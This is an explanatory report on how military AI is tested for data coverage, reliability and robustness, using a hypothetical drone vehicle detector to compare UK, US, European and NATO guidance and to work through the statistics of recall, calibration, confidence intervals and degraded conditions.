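Here *t* is the number of factors in each combination, the numerator is the number of combinations that appear in the data set *D*, and the denominator is the number of valid combinations. For pairs, the sixteen scenes score 160/160, or 100 percent. They contain 160 of the 640 three-way combinations, so they score 25 percent there. Sixty-four well-chosen scenes, four times as many, could cover all 640, but they would contain only a quarter of the four-way combinations.

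The score also depends on how testers define the factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for systems that answer questions about images. Suppose the army treats target and camouflage as one factor with 16 levels, such as "cargo truck under a net". Covering every pair now takes at least 64 scenes, and one of them must show that truck and net at a woodland edge. The army therefore needs to see the list of factors to judge a developer's claim of full pairwise coverage.

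All sixteen scenes contain a military vehicle, so the team also needs scenes with only tractors and hay bales to count false alarms. It needs many pictures of each scene, too, because one picture gives a poor estimate of a rate.

### What makes the data good enough

Under JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends that teams show their data to be correct by demonstrating four properties:

- **Relevant:** the data suit the intended behavior in the operational design domain. Photographs of tanks in deserts would contribute little to a detector for farmland.
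- **Complete:** they come from across the possible inputs and take account of how common things are in the real world.
- **Balanced:** the mix suits the model that the team is training, which may mean including more examples of rare classes than occur in reality.
- **Accurate:** they reflect the real application closely enough. The training camera should resemble the drone's camera, and the boxes that people drew around vehicles should fit.

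A data set can be both representative and balanced only if every class is equally common in actual use. The European Defence Agency, an EU body that supports defense cooperation, defines both terms in its white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). A data set is representative when its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in actual use, and balanced when every class contributes equally. If one vehicle in 500 on the farmland is a tank, a representative set of 40,000 photographs of single vehicles would include only about 80 tanks, perhaps too few to learn from.

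Adding too many rare cases to the training data can also cause errors. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses the term "giraffing" for when a model trained on too many pictures of giraffes finds giraffes in pictures that have none. Similarly, a detector trained on thousands of nets might mistake hedges for nets.

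There seems to be no simple rule for the right mix. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study with several older learning algorithms, found that skewed data could raise performance as well as lower it, and that adding data did not always remove the effect. The detector's team would have to try several mixes and measure the results.

### Keeping the test images apart

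British teams must produce three separate sets of data. Developers use training data to adjust the model and test data to help judge when it has trained enough, and a separate team uses verification data to check its performance. American developers would mostly call the British test data "validation data", and they use "test data" for images that played no part in training or tuning. They may then divide those images into one set for themselves and one for independent testers.

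Splitting a data set at random may not keep the verification data separate. A drone that films one parked truck for a minute at 30 frames a second produces 1,800 nearly identical pictures. If the team divides them randomly into three sets, the verifiers will be testing the detector on a truck it has already seen. The UK ministry recommends collecting verification data separately where possible, and including cases inside, on and beyond the boundaries of the domain. If a team splits a single data set, it should check that each part has the same characteristics as the whole.

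American developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing, which for the detector would mean 4,000 to 12,000 photographs. The US Department of Defense warns against using test data that is too similar to the training data, because the results may not apply to conditions that the model will encounter but did not train on. It also warns against using data that is too different, because the model may fail and the evaluators may learn nothing useful from the failure.

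*Systematic Training and Testing* includes a measure of this gap, called set difference combinatorial coverage. It is the share of combinations in one data set that are missing from another. Suppose video from an army exercise contains 120 of the detector's 160 pairs, and 18 of those never occur in the training photographs. The result is 18/120, or 15 percent, and testers can look up which pairs are new. The Pentagon still regards this measure as a research topic. It also says that metrics are generally lacking for whether the data match the place where the system will operate, and that expert judgment "will likely have to suffice" until later tests.

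### Who has to show that the tests cover the domain

The UK ministry requires teams to demonstrate performance across the whole domain but only recommends that they measure how much of it their tests cover. The detector's team could comply by presenting good results from a dozen sensibly chosen places, without calculating what share of the possible conditions those places represent.

One measure the ministry suggests, "structural coverage" of the model, may not be very useful. For a neural network, it usually means counting how many of the model's internal units the test images activate. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites early experiments in which such scores had no significant correlation with performance or with resistance to attack. A high score may only mean that the test images share the training images' biases. If neither set contains a truck under a net,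 the test images could activate every unit in the network without testing that case.

The Pentagon's guidebook advises government test teams to divide their work into four steps: evaluate the data, evaluate the model, test the complete system with the model inside it, and track the system in service. In the first step, the team starts by asking whether the data cover the operational domain. It also asks how good any synthetic data are, whether anyone has deliberately contaminated the data (data poisoning), and whether it can defend the way it divided the data. Not every program needs to answer every question.

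The data questions reflect a binding rule, Instruction 5000.61, which requires the department's components to verify and validate the data behind a model and accredit (formally approve) them for a specific use. For the detector, verification would include checking that a box labeled "tank" contains a tank, and validation would include checking that the photographs cover the farmland where the army expects to operate. Accreditation for farmland would not extend to a town. When the guidebook came out in February 2025, however, there was no official guidance on how to meet the instruction's data requirements.

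The department is also wary of relying on a table like the one of sixteen scenes. Many standard test designs assume that performance changes smoothly between the tested points, which is often untrue of trained networks. The department therefore suggests testing more closely spaced points over a wider range, and adding searches in which each result determines the next test. If the detector detected the tank in scene 10 with low confidence, testers would change the height and haze a little at a time until it missed the tank.

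An annex to the European Defence Agency's white paper sets out a ten-step process, numbered from Level 0 (an idea) to Level 9 (monitoring in service). Each level ends with a review. The head of the laboratory typically leads the Level 0 review, and military reviewers join the panel at Level 1. Synthetic or simulated data can be enough through Level 3, but from Level 4 the team must use real data that represent the intended use.

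The agency pays particular attention to dividing what it calls the "infinite test space" into scenarios. At Level 3, the team identifies factors that make a situation critical, investigates how they cause trouble, and groups scenarios by cause. If nets and cut branches both defeat the detector by breaking up a vehicle's outline, for example, the team might treat them as one kind of problem. By Level 5, the team must document how it divided the space, justify its choice of critical and borderline scenarios, and analyze the risk from those it will not test. For the detector, the team would have to go through the 480 three-way combinations missing from the sixteen scenes and say which ones matter. It would probably then notice the missing case of the truck under the net at the woodland edge.

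The agency offers its white paper as "food for thought", so no ministry has to follow the process. The texts of NATO's standard and India's ETAI framework were not available, so their rules on test data cannot be compared here.

### Factors nobody listed

A coverage score counts only the factors on the list. Season is missing from the detector's list, so the team could stage all sixteen scenes in July and score 100 percent for pairs without testing the detector in January, when hedges are bare and shadows are long.

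Judging a set of tests by the failures it finds gives some protection. *M$^3$-Test* runs a complete library of tests and then checks which failures a smaller selection would have missed. The army could do something similar with cheap simulated images of all 1,024 combinations before choosing which scenes to stage. This would improve the choice of scenes, but it wouldn't add a missing condition, such as winter, to the list.

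In war, an opponent has good reason to introduce new factors. The European Defence Agency says that regulators in civil aviation plan changes to the operating conditions well in advance, while in military operations the enemy may change them overnight. In its example, soldiers cover anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation during the night, and by morning a fighter aircraft's detection system no longer finds them. The fighter's side may want to retrain the model before the next mission but have no time to repeat the full set of tests. The agency says that new ways of approving such rapid updates still "need to be invented".

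### Enemy vehicles and synthetic images

The European Defence Agency notes that military data are often scarce, incomplete or too specific, and that a move to a new environment can make existing data obsolete. An army can photograph its own trucks in a wood at any time, for example, but may have only a few blurred photographs of an enemy's newest tank. A British team that finds such a gap should set out how to deal with it in the later stages of the project.

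One option is to generate the missing images by computer, but a model may rely on image features that people don't notice. If the software draws tanks with slightly sharper edges than real cameras produce, the images could convince a reviewer while teaching the detector that sharp edges mean "tank". The detector would then score well on other synthetic images but miss real tanks. The UK ministry therefore recommends validating synthetic data for how the AI processes it as well as how it looks to people.

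The Pentagon adds that developers and operators usually don't know in advance which patterns in the data a model will rely on. It suggests comparing the real and synthetic images statistically, for example with principal components analysis, which finds the main ways a dataset varies. Developers should also watch during training for a gap between the model's performance on real and synthetic inputs. Both checks need a reasonable number of real images, so they are weakest for the new enemy tank, where the army needs synthetic images most.

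Read strictly, the European rule for Level 4 would hold back a detector for that tank until someone obtained real photographs of it. The agency also points to methods that need less data, such as adapting a model already trained for civil protection.

### Suppliers who keep their training data

All of these checks are easier when testers can see the training data. Without that access, nobody outside the company can calculate which pairs of conditions are missing from the data or confirm that the verification images are not in it.

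The UK ministry requires teams to assure and document the origin of all training and test data, including data from third parties, and to have as much confidence in AI they buy as in AI made for the ministry. If a supplier's evidence is insufficient, the team may have to create extra assurance capabilities of its own. But the ministry only recommends that teams consider access to data and algorithms when they write the contract, which is when a buyer has the most power to get it.

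The Pentagon also advises its teams to settle access in the contract. It expects some contractors to hesitate to share their synthetic data because they consider them valuable intellectual property, which would make testing take longer. It suggests that a program could invite bids with different levels of data sharing, so the buyer could compare the price of the data with the cost of the extra tests. If testers cannot run the model separately from the rest of the system, they should include tests for common weaknesses of machine learning, such as large changes in output caused by small changes in input.

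A good data card would be some help to the army, since it should describe the sources of the data and their known limitations. The army might learn from it, for example, that every photograph of a truck came from the same training ground. Without a data card or the right to see the photographs, the army could still stage its sixteen scenes, but it would not know which of them closely resembled the photographs used to train the detector.

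## How reliability is measured

After the army flies the detector over its staged scenes, it knows which vehicles the detector found and which it missed. Calling the detector reliable also requires choosing a measure, working out how much a limited number of trials can prove, and deciding what result is good enough. The frameworks disagree on what "reliability" covers.

### One word, several meanings

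Military engineers have traditionally defined reliability as a system's ability to complete a mission without failure. CSIAC, a Pentagon information center for cybersecurity and information systems, starts from this definition and notes that engineers generally understand how traditional systems fail. AI adds new kinds of failure, and some go unnoticed. An engine failure on a drone is obvious, but if its detection software misses a tank, the drone still returns on time and the soldier operating it sees no sign that anything went wrong.

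The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term reliability "in its broadest sense", to cover three qualities. A system is reliable if its behavior achieves the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria. It is robust if it responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design, and secure if it withstands data loss and attack without creating security problems for the systems around it. The ministry lists resilience (recovering from failure) and maintainability as related needs.

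Reliability in the narrow sense, how consistently a system performs acceptably inside its operational design domain, is the easiest to quantify, but British documents differ on how predictable the system must be. The directive says that outputs need not be entirely predictable. *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, a training card made with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), calls for "predictable outcomes" under conditions that include extreme ones. A trained network can meet the directive's standard with a good overall rate of acceptable performance, even if nobody can predict its answer on a given frame. The card's standard is harder to meet, but the card is only an aid to discussion and, unlike the directive, is not binding.

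NATO also counts robustness as part of reliability, but promises to test robustness within "well-defined use cases". The British definition of robustness concerns inputs outside the intended design, so a supplier selling to both might need two different tests to show that its system is robust. India's *UNSG Submission*, a statement on military AI for the UN Secretary-General, makes "reliability and robustness" a single principle and defines neither. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommended that the Pentagon adapt its term "reliable" to match the term "reliability" used by NIST, the US civilian standards agency.

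Even with a shared vocabulary, evaluators would still need to specify what the system is for. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that reliability depends on how a system is used and who uses it, so it makes little sense to ask whether a system is reliable in general.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In May 2024, CDAO announced four test frameworks, covering the AI model, its interaction with people, its integration into larger systems, and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). The model framework covers the data and algorithms as well as the finished model. CDAO called the set a first step and promised guidebooks with more technical detail. A different office in the US Department of Defense set out the basic measures of model performance in a 2025 guidebook on developmental testing.

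Suppose the army collects 15 hours of video in which 300 military vehicles come into view. The detector puts boxes around 270 of them and misses 30. It also puts 90 boxes around tractors, hay bales and sheds. The 270 hits are true positives (TP), the 30 misses are false negatives (FN), and the 90 mistaken boxes are false positives (FP). Two measures follow:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{270}{300} = 90\%$$

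$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{270}{360} = 75\%$$

Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that contain a real vehicle. A detector can score perfectly on one and badly on the other. It would have perfect recall if it put boxes around everything in sight, and perfect precision if it marked only a single obvious tank.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is worse for this purpose. The department gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless. Accuracy is also hard to define for the vehicle detector, because it counts true negatives (correct answers of "no vehicle here"), and any empty patch of a frame could be one.

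Precision also depends on how common vehicles are. The trial had 20 an hour. On a real patrol with two an hour, the same detector would find an average of 1.8 an hour. If it still produced six false alarms an hour, its precision would fall from 75 percent to 23 percent.

Counting false alarms by time or area avoids this problem:

$$\text{False alarms per hour} = \frac{FP}{\text{hours of video}} = \frac{90}{15} = 6$$

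If the drone searched 60 square kilometers, its 90 false alarms work out to 1.5 per square kilometer. A drone flying twice as fast over similar ground would produce about the same number per square kilometer but twice as many per hour, and the hourly rate is the one the soldier has to cope with. Both rates are averages, so six false alarms an hour could mean one every ten minutes, or all 90 in a single farmyard and none anywhere else.

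### The rules behind the count

All of these figures rest on a rule for what counts as finding a vehicle. Developers usually compare the detector's box with the one a person drew, using a measure called intersection over union:

$$IoU = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{total area covered by the two boxes}}$$

Suppose a person marks a truck with a box 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap by 600 square pixels and together cover 1,000, a ratio of 0.6. Under the common threshold of 0.5, the detector has found the truck. Under a stricter threshold of 0.75, it has missed the truck and raised a false alarm, even though its box would still direct a soldier to the right place.

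The army also has to decide whether it counts as a hit when a truck is in view for 20 seconds and the detector draws a box around it for only half a second. It could reasonably require the box to stay on the screen long enough for a person to notice.

An overall score can also hide poor performance on one class. Suppose the 300 vehicles were 20 tanks, 80 armored carriers and 200 trucks, and the detector found 10, 72 and 188 of them. Its recall is 50 percent for tanks, 90 percent for carriers and 94 percent for trucks. Pooling all the vehicles (a "micro-average") gives 90 percent, while averaging the three rates (a "macro-average") gives 78 percent. The department describes both methods. Neither average shows that the detector misses half the tanks, so the contract should require a separate recall figure for each class.

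### Choosing a confidence threshold

Raising the detector's confidence threshold removes false alarms and real vehicles together. The same 15 hours of video could produce these results:

| Lowest score shown | Vehicles found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | False alarms per hour | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 270 | 90 | 90% | 75% | 6.0 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 250 | 50 | 83% | 83% | 3.3 | 0.83 |
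| 0.9 | 180 | 20 | 60% | 90% | 1.3 | 0.72 |

The last column combines precision and recall into one score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The middle row has the highest F1 only because F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. An army that fears ambush by tanks would probably choose the top row and accept some false alarms from tractors. The US Department of Defense points out that, for most real missions, decision makers would prefer one of two models with the same F1 over the other, since some levels of precision or recall are unacceptable. It says that using the wrong metric can do more harm than using none, and it wants testers to find out what users value and check that the developer trained the model toward the same goal.

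Average precision, a standard score in research on object detectors, sums up performance over all thresholds. The developer ranks the boxes by confidence, works down the list, and multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point:

$$AP = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Here *R* is recall, *P* is precision and *k* is the position in the list. With only the three thresholds in the table, starting from the strictest, the sum is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.233 × 0.833 + 0.067 × 0.75, or about 0.78. A real calculation would use every box. The 30 vehicles that the detector never found add nothing to the score.

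Average precision helps a developer compare two network designs before anyone has chosen a threshold. It is less useful to the army, which will use one threshold, because a detector could earn a high score mainly from its results at thresholds the army would never choose. Published scores usually also average over classes, which can again hide the results for tanks.

### Whether the scores mean what they seem to mean

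A soldier who sees a score of 0.8 next to a box may assume that there is an 80 percent chance of a real vehicle. If that is true, and the same holds for the other scores, the detector is well calibrated. Testers check by sorting the boxes into groups with similar scores and counting the real vehicles in each:

| Average score | Boxes | Real vehicles | Share that are real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
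| 0.95 | 200 | 180 | 90% | 5 points |
| 0.80 | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 points |
| 0.60 | 60 | 20 | 33% | 27 points |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, weights each gap by the group's share of all boxes:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share real}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

where *n* with subscript *b* is the number of boxes in group *b*, and *N* is the total. The result for the detector is 10 percentage points. That average hides the fact that the detector is most overconfident where the soldier most needs help, among the doubtful boxes.

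Because 270 of the 360 boxes contain real vehicles, a detector that gave every box a score of 0.75 would have a calibration error of zero, but its scores wouldn't help the soldier tell the good boxes from the bad. Calibration error also leaves out missed vehicles, which have no box and therefore no score. It also depends on how common vehicles are in the trial. On the quiet patrol with two vehicles an hour, far fewer of the boxes scored at 0.95 would be real.

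The choice of average also matters for models that produce a quantity instead of a label. Suppose two later versions of the detector estimate the distance to each of five vehicles. The first is wrong by 30 meters every time, while the second is wrong by 10 meters four times and by 110 meters once. The mean absolute error is 30 meters for both. Taking the square root of the mean squared error instead gives 30 meters for the first version and 50 for the second, because squaring gives more weight to large errors. The department warns that extreme errors are not unusual in machine learning, so testers may need to examine the worst cases separately.

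### What 300 vehicles can prove

The detector found 90 percent of the vehicles in one trial. With another 300 it might find 264 or 277 just by chance. A confidence interval shows how much room to leave for this. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for rates, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If the army repeated the whole trial many times, about 95 percent of the intervals it calculated would contain the detector's true rate. For 270 out of 300, the interval runs from about 86 to 93 percent.

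Smaller trials leave much more doubt. A trial in which the detector found 54 of 60 vehicles would also give a rate of 90 percent, but the interval would run from 80 to 95 percent. For the 20 tanks, of which the detector found 10, the interval runs from 30 to 70 percent.

The contract requires the detector to find at least 90 percent. Whether 270 out of 300 passes depends on how the army reads that requirement. If only the observed rate has to reach 90 percent, 270 is just enough. If the whole confidence interval has to lie above 90 percent, the detector has to find at least 281.

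The stricter reading protects soldiers from inadequate detectors but often fails adequate ones. A detector with a true rate of 92 percent meets the requirement, yet it would find the 281 or more vehicles needed to pass in only about one trial in six. The army would have to show it nearly 1,700 vehicles to give it a four-in-five chance of passing. Under the looser reading, a detector with a true rate of 88 percent would sometimes pass by luck. If the requirement specifies only "90 percent," whoever analyzes the results chooses the reading, and may by then know which one the detector would pass.

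### Proving that failures are rare

For some failures, even 1 percent is too many. Suppose the army requires that the detector's software freeze on fewer than one flight in a hundred. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of *n* flights in a row without a freeze would be 0.99 to the power of *n*. The army can claim 95 percent confidence once that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

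It therefore needs 299 flights without a single freeze. For a limit of one flight in a thousand, it needs 2,995. The number also rises with the confidence that the army wants:

| Confidence | Failure rate below 10% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 161 | 1,609 |
| 90% | 22 | 230 | 2,302 |
| 95% | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 99% | 44 | 459 | 4,603 |

A plan that allows no failures requires the fewest flights, but good systems often fail it. Software with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would complete 299 flights without a freeze only 22 percent of the time. The army could allow one freeze, but it would have to decide that in advance and fly 473 times to keep the same confidence. If the software froze on flight 250 and the army fixed the fault, it could not count the first 249 flights toward the total, because those flights tested different software.

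At four flights a day, 299 flights would take about 75 days, and 2,995 would take more than two years. An army that wants evidence about very rare failures will therefore have to rely partly on simulation, or on limits that keep a failure from doing much harm. The UK Ministry of Defence requires such limits, partly because they make risks easier to quantify. The limits can restrict where or when a system works, or what it may do. If the detector only advises a soldier, for example, the army can estimate the harm from a false alarm more easily than if a weapon fires at whatever the detector marks.

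### Why video frames are not separate trials

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the next. Consecutive frames of drone video are not independent. If the detector finds a parked truck in one frame, it will almost certainly find it in the nearly identical next one, which therefore adds almost no information. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contains 300 frames, but they cannot be counted as the 299 independent trials required.

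Statisticians estimate how much information such data contain with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of frames, *m* is the number of frames per vehicle, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results are for the same vehicle, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the developer films ten vehicles for one second each and the detector succeeds on 270 of the 300 frames. If ρ is 0.9, the 300 frames provide about as much information as 11 independent trials. The interval then runs from roughly 61 to 98 percent, instead of the 86 to 93 percent it would be if all the frames were independent.

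Counting vehicles instead of frames removes most of the problem. Some remains if all 300 vehicles share one field on one cloudless afternoon, because whatever helps or hurts the detector there affects all of them. The army should ask how many places, days and vehicles a reported rate is based on. No formula can correct for conditions that the trial left out, so even a narrow interval applies only to conditions like those in the test.

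### Who sets the pass mark

Under JSP 936, project teams set their own performance targets and must demonstrate them "to a level of confidence that is commensurate with the risk associated with failure". The UK Ministry of Defence recommends that each requirement come with a plan for demonstrating it and a meaningful measure of acceptable performance, in testing and in operation. Teams should also justify the measures they use to tune the AI.

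The rule about confidence is sensible. As the table of flight numbers shows, moving from 80 to 99 percent confidence nearly triples the length of the test. But the directive does not match confidence levels to levels of risk or say whether "confidence" means a statistical figure. One team could set 95 percent for a major risk and plan 299 flights. Another could fly 30 times without a freeze, consult its engineers and record that confidence was high. At 95 percent confidence, 30 clean flights rule out only failure rates of about 10 percent or more. Both teams could argue that they had followed the rule, and the risk owner would need to know some statistics to see the difference.

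*Measuring Reliability*, another training card made with Dstl, states that combat may demand much higher thresholds than training does, and refers teams to a library of similar projects in Part 2 of the directive for guidance on testing. It also lists aspects of reliability to test, including fluency of generated text, personalization, speed of learning and freedom from bias. Few of these have much to do with a vehicle detector, so a team that took the list literally could spend a lot of time on it without setting an acceptable rate of missed tanks.

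### At least as good as a soldier

Where AI replaces or supplements an existing method, British teams must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the directive says that a principle called "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE) "may be appropriate". Under GALE, the AI has to do at least as well overall as those targets. *Measuring Reliability* is stricter and requires AI that replaces people or established methods to be at least as reliable as they are.

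With good data, the comparison works well. Suppose a soldier watches the same 15 hours of video without help and finds 255 of the 300 vehicles, or 85 percent:

| | Soldier found it | Soldier missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector found it** | 240 | 30 |
| **Detector missed it** | 15 | 15 |

The detector leads the soldier by 5 percentage points. Showing both the same video is a much better design than showing them different vehicles, because the army can base its analysis on the 45 vehicles that only one of them found. The 95 percent interval for the lead runs from about 0.7 to 9.3 points. If the soldier had watched 300 different vehicles, the interval would have run from slightly below zero to about 10 points, and the army could not have ruled out a tie.

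Even so, the table contains 15 vehicles that the soldier would have found and the detector missed. Under the word "globally", the detector can make up for them by finding others that the soldier missed. If those 15 include most of the tanks, the detector may count as equivalent but still perform worse in battle. The army would also have to compare false alarms, because a detector that raises six an hour is no improvement on a soldier who raises one.

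The principle is hard to apply when nobody has measured the old method. The directive refers to existing performance targets, but armies do not necessarily set a target for how many vehicles a soldier watching a screen should find. Without a target or a measured rate, the team has no baseline for equivalence. It could ask experienced soldiers to estimate their own success, but they usually never learn which vehicles they missed. It could borrow a figure from another study, but the cameras and terrain would be different. Running the trial with a soldier is the only one of these options that measures the soldier's performance under the same conditions. Research trials with human participants fall under a separate British directive, JSP 536, so the team would need to allow time for its requirements.

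The team must then decide which soldier to test. A rested volunteer who knows that 300 vehicles are coming will probably do better than a tired soldier in the fifth hour of a dull patrol, so a team that wants its detector to pass has an incentive to choose the tired soldier. A fair comparison would use ordinary conditions, which should be written down before the trial.

Some AI does work that nobody did before. If the army has 50 drones but only enough people to watch five, a detector on the other 45 replaces no one, and even a poor detector is better than leaving them unwatched. Requiring the AI to perform as well as the people it replaces therefore sets no useful minimum. The team must still set a target, based on how many missed vehicles and false alarms the army can tolerate in the mission.

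### No published thresholds

No public document from the US Department of Defense, the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO or India appears to set a general numerical pass mark for the reliability of military AI. The British directive and the American toolkit leave the figure to project teams, and NATO's principle does not specify a measure. IndiaAI, an Indian government website, describes ETAI as a risk-based framework with a comprehensive set of criteria, some of which may be numerical.

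Individual contracts may well contain figures that the ministries keep secret, with good reason, because an enemy who knew that a detector misses half of all tanks could plan around it. That reason hardly applies to the method of measuring reliability. A ministry could publish the confidence it requires at each level of risk, or the smallest number of independent trials it accepts, without revealing how well any particular system works.

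## How robustness is measured

Robustness is how well a system performs when conditions worsen or change, or when someone deliberately interferes with it. Defense bodies define the scope of the term differently, so a supplier can truthfully call a detector robust when it doesn't meet the buyer's definition.

### Inside the domain or outside it

The UK Ministry of Defence looks for an appropriate response to inputs outside the intended design. Much test practice instead measures how far performance falls when familiar inputs become hazier, darker or noisier. Many of these changes can occur within the operational design domain. The definitions annex of the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) describes a robust system as one that maintains its performance "under any circumstances", which no real system could do. It uses a separate term, model correctness,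 for performance in normal conditions within the domain.

Suppose snow falls on the farmland where the army uses its vehicle detector. One version registers that the scene is unlike its training photographs, stops drawing boxes and prompts the soldier to watch the video unaided. This version is robust under the British definition because it responds appropriately, but not under the European definition because it no longer finds vehicles.

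A second version loses only five percentage points of recall (the share of vehicles found) in the thickest haze and heaviest rain that the army permits, which would satisfy most tests of degraded inputs. In snow, however, it labels drifts as trucks with a confidence of 0.95 and gives no warning, so it doesn't meet the British definition. A supplier could deliver either version under a contract that asks only for a "robust" detector.

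### Plotting performance against severity

The simplest robustness test takes ordinary pictures, makes them worse by known amounts and measures the detector at each step. For haze, the army might get these results:

| Visibility | Recall | Loss relative to clear air | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | none | 6 |
| 5 km | 86% | 4% | 6 |
| 2 km | 74% | 18% | 7 |
| 1 km | 41% | 54% | 3 |

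The third column comes from a standard formula:

$$\text{Relative loss} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{degraded score}}{\text{clean score}}$$

Recall falls gradually as visibility drops to 2 kilometers, then steeply below that. The testers should add measurements between 2 kilometers and 1, and the army might then write a visibility limit into the operational design domain. False alarms halve in the thickest haze, probably because the detector is reporting fewer objects overall.

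Relative loss can make a weak detector look better than a strong one. A detector whose recall falls from 60 to 57 percent has a relative loss of only 5 percent, while one whose recall falls from 90 to 72 percent has a relative loss of 20 percent. The second still finds more vehicles, so the army needs the recall scores as well as the losses.

Losses in performance can vary widely between conditions. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that search for missing people in drone pictures, using nine simulated conditions at three severities each. They set each detector's confidence threshold on clean pictures and kept it fixed, since a rescue team cannot retune its detector for every change in the weather during a mission. On one of the two datasets, rain reduced the detectors' recall by at most 11 percent. The most severe low light reduced recall to zero on both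 datasets, although it simulated dim dusk rather than full darkness. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because a score that does not depend on the threshold also collapsed.

The result was similar with real photographs. In 300 taken by drones at night, the detector found 2 of 759 people. A rescuer would not have known it was failing, because the screen looks the same when the detector misses everyone as when no one is there.

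### What a severity level means

Severity scales are harder to compare than they look. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated smoke and dust that reduced image contrast to almost the same level, but one detector had a recall of 39 percent in the smoke and 6 percent in the dust. A supplier's promise that a detector tolerates a certain loss of contrast therefore means very little unless the contract also says what causes the loss.

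The effect of blur also depends on the size of the target. In the same benchmark, the strongest motion blur stretched over 100 pixels in the large pictures and 16 in the small ones, though most of the people in both were about the same size in pixels. The blur was equally severe relative to the frame, but much more severe relative to a person in the large pictures. *AVID* (2026), a benchmark for tiny targets seen from the air, sets its severities for pictures of 320 by 256 pixels because a blur of a few pixels can affect much of a target 8 to 16 pixels wide. For the army's detector, a sensible scale would measure blur relative to the length of a truck in the picture.

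*AVID* also degrades color and infrared images, separately and then together, with seven kinds of damage at five severities each. If the army adds an infrared camera to the drone, it will need separate results for damage to the color images, the infrared images, and both. The detector might cope with the loss of either camera but not with damage to both, and a single average would hide that.

### Why an average cannot choose between two detectors

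Suppose two suppliers test their detectors in haze, light rain and dusk. Detector A finds 85 percent of vehicles in haze, 85 percent in rain and 40 percent at dusk. Detector B finds 70 percent in each condition. Both average 70 percent, and the army has tested enough vehicles in each condition to rule out luck.

The average treats the three conditions as equally common and equally important. If they are not equally common, the comparison changes:

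| Haze | Rain | Poor light | Detector A finds | Detector B finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of vehicles | 1/3 | 1/3 | 70% | 70% |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 80.5% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 49% | 70% |

If *p* is the share of vehicles that appear in poor light, Detector A finds 85 − 45*p* percent of all vehicles. It does better than B when *p* is below one third.

The army could estimate *p* from weather records in peacetime, but in war the enemy can influence it. If the enemy learns that Detector A is weak in the evening, it can move its tanks then, and A's good results in haze will be of little use. The enemy can't gain a similar advantage over B by choosing among these three conditions.

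B is still not necessarily the better choice. The army could forbid the use of A in poor light, have soldiers watch the video in the evening, and get 85 percent recall for the rest of the day. It could also buy both detectors and use B only in the evening, which would raise the average to 80 percent. Or it might decide that a detector must find at least 80 percent of vehicles to be worth carrying, in which case B fails in all three conditions. The choice depends on the mission, the lowest acceptable score in any one condition, and whether the soldier can tell when the detector is operating in conditions where it performs poorly.

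For these reasons the army should ask for the worst result alongside the average. *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, a British training card, recommends testing AI under extreme and failure-prone conditions to find its limits. But the worst result gets lower as testers add harsher conditions, so a supplier that tests in twenty conditions will usually report a worse minimum than one that tests in three. The army should therefore fix the list of conditions before it compares suppliers.

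### New places, seasons and cameras

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on, requires a different test. In a degradation test, each hazy picture has a clear version for comparison, so testers know what caused a drop in performance. In a shift test, they collect new pictures, which usually differ from the originals in several ways at once, so the cause is harder to identify.

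Suppose the detector finds 90 percent of vehicles at a farm in July but only 61 percent there in January, after the army has switched to a new camera. To separate the effects of season and camera, the testers fly the old camera in January and find 80 percent, then fly the new one in July and find 84 percent. Winter alone lowers the detection rate by 10 points and the new camera alone lowers it by 6, but together they lower it by 29. Adding the results of the two separate tests would have predicted a drop of only 16 points.

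The basic measure of robustness is the gap between a system's scores on familiar and new data. The European Defence Agency separates three cases, which it lists under reliability instead of robustness. Testers measure performance on data similar to the training data and on data with some variation. When the data differ significantly, they measure whether the system can identify the difference. This division makes sense for the detector, which a team can reasonably expect to find trucks beside bare hedges. In a desert, it may be enough for the detector to report that the scene is too different from its training data.

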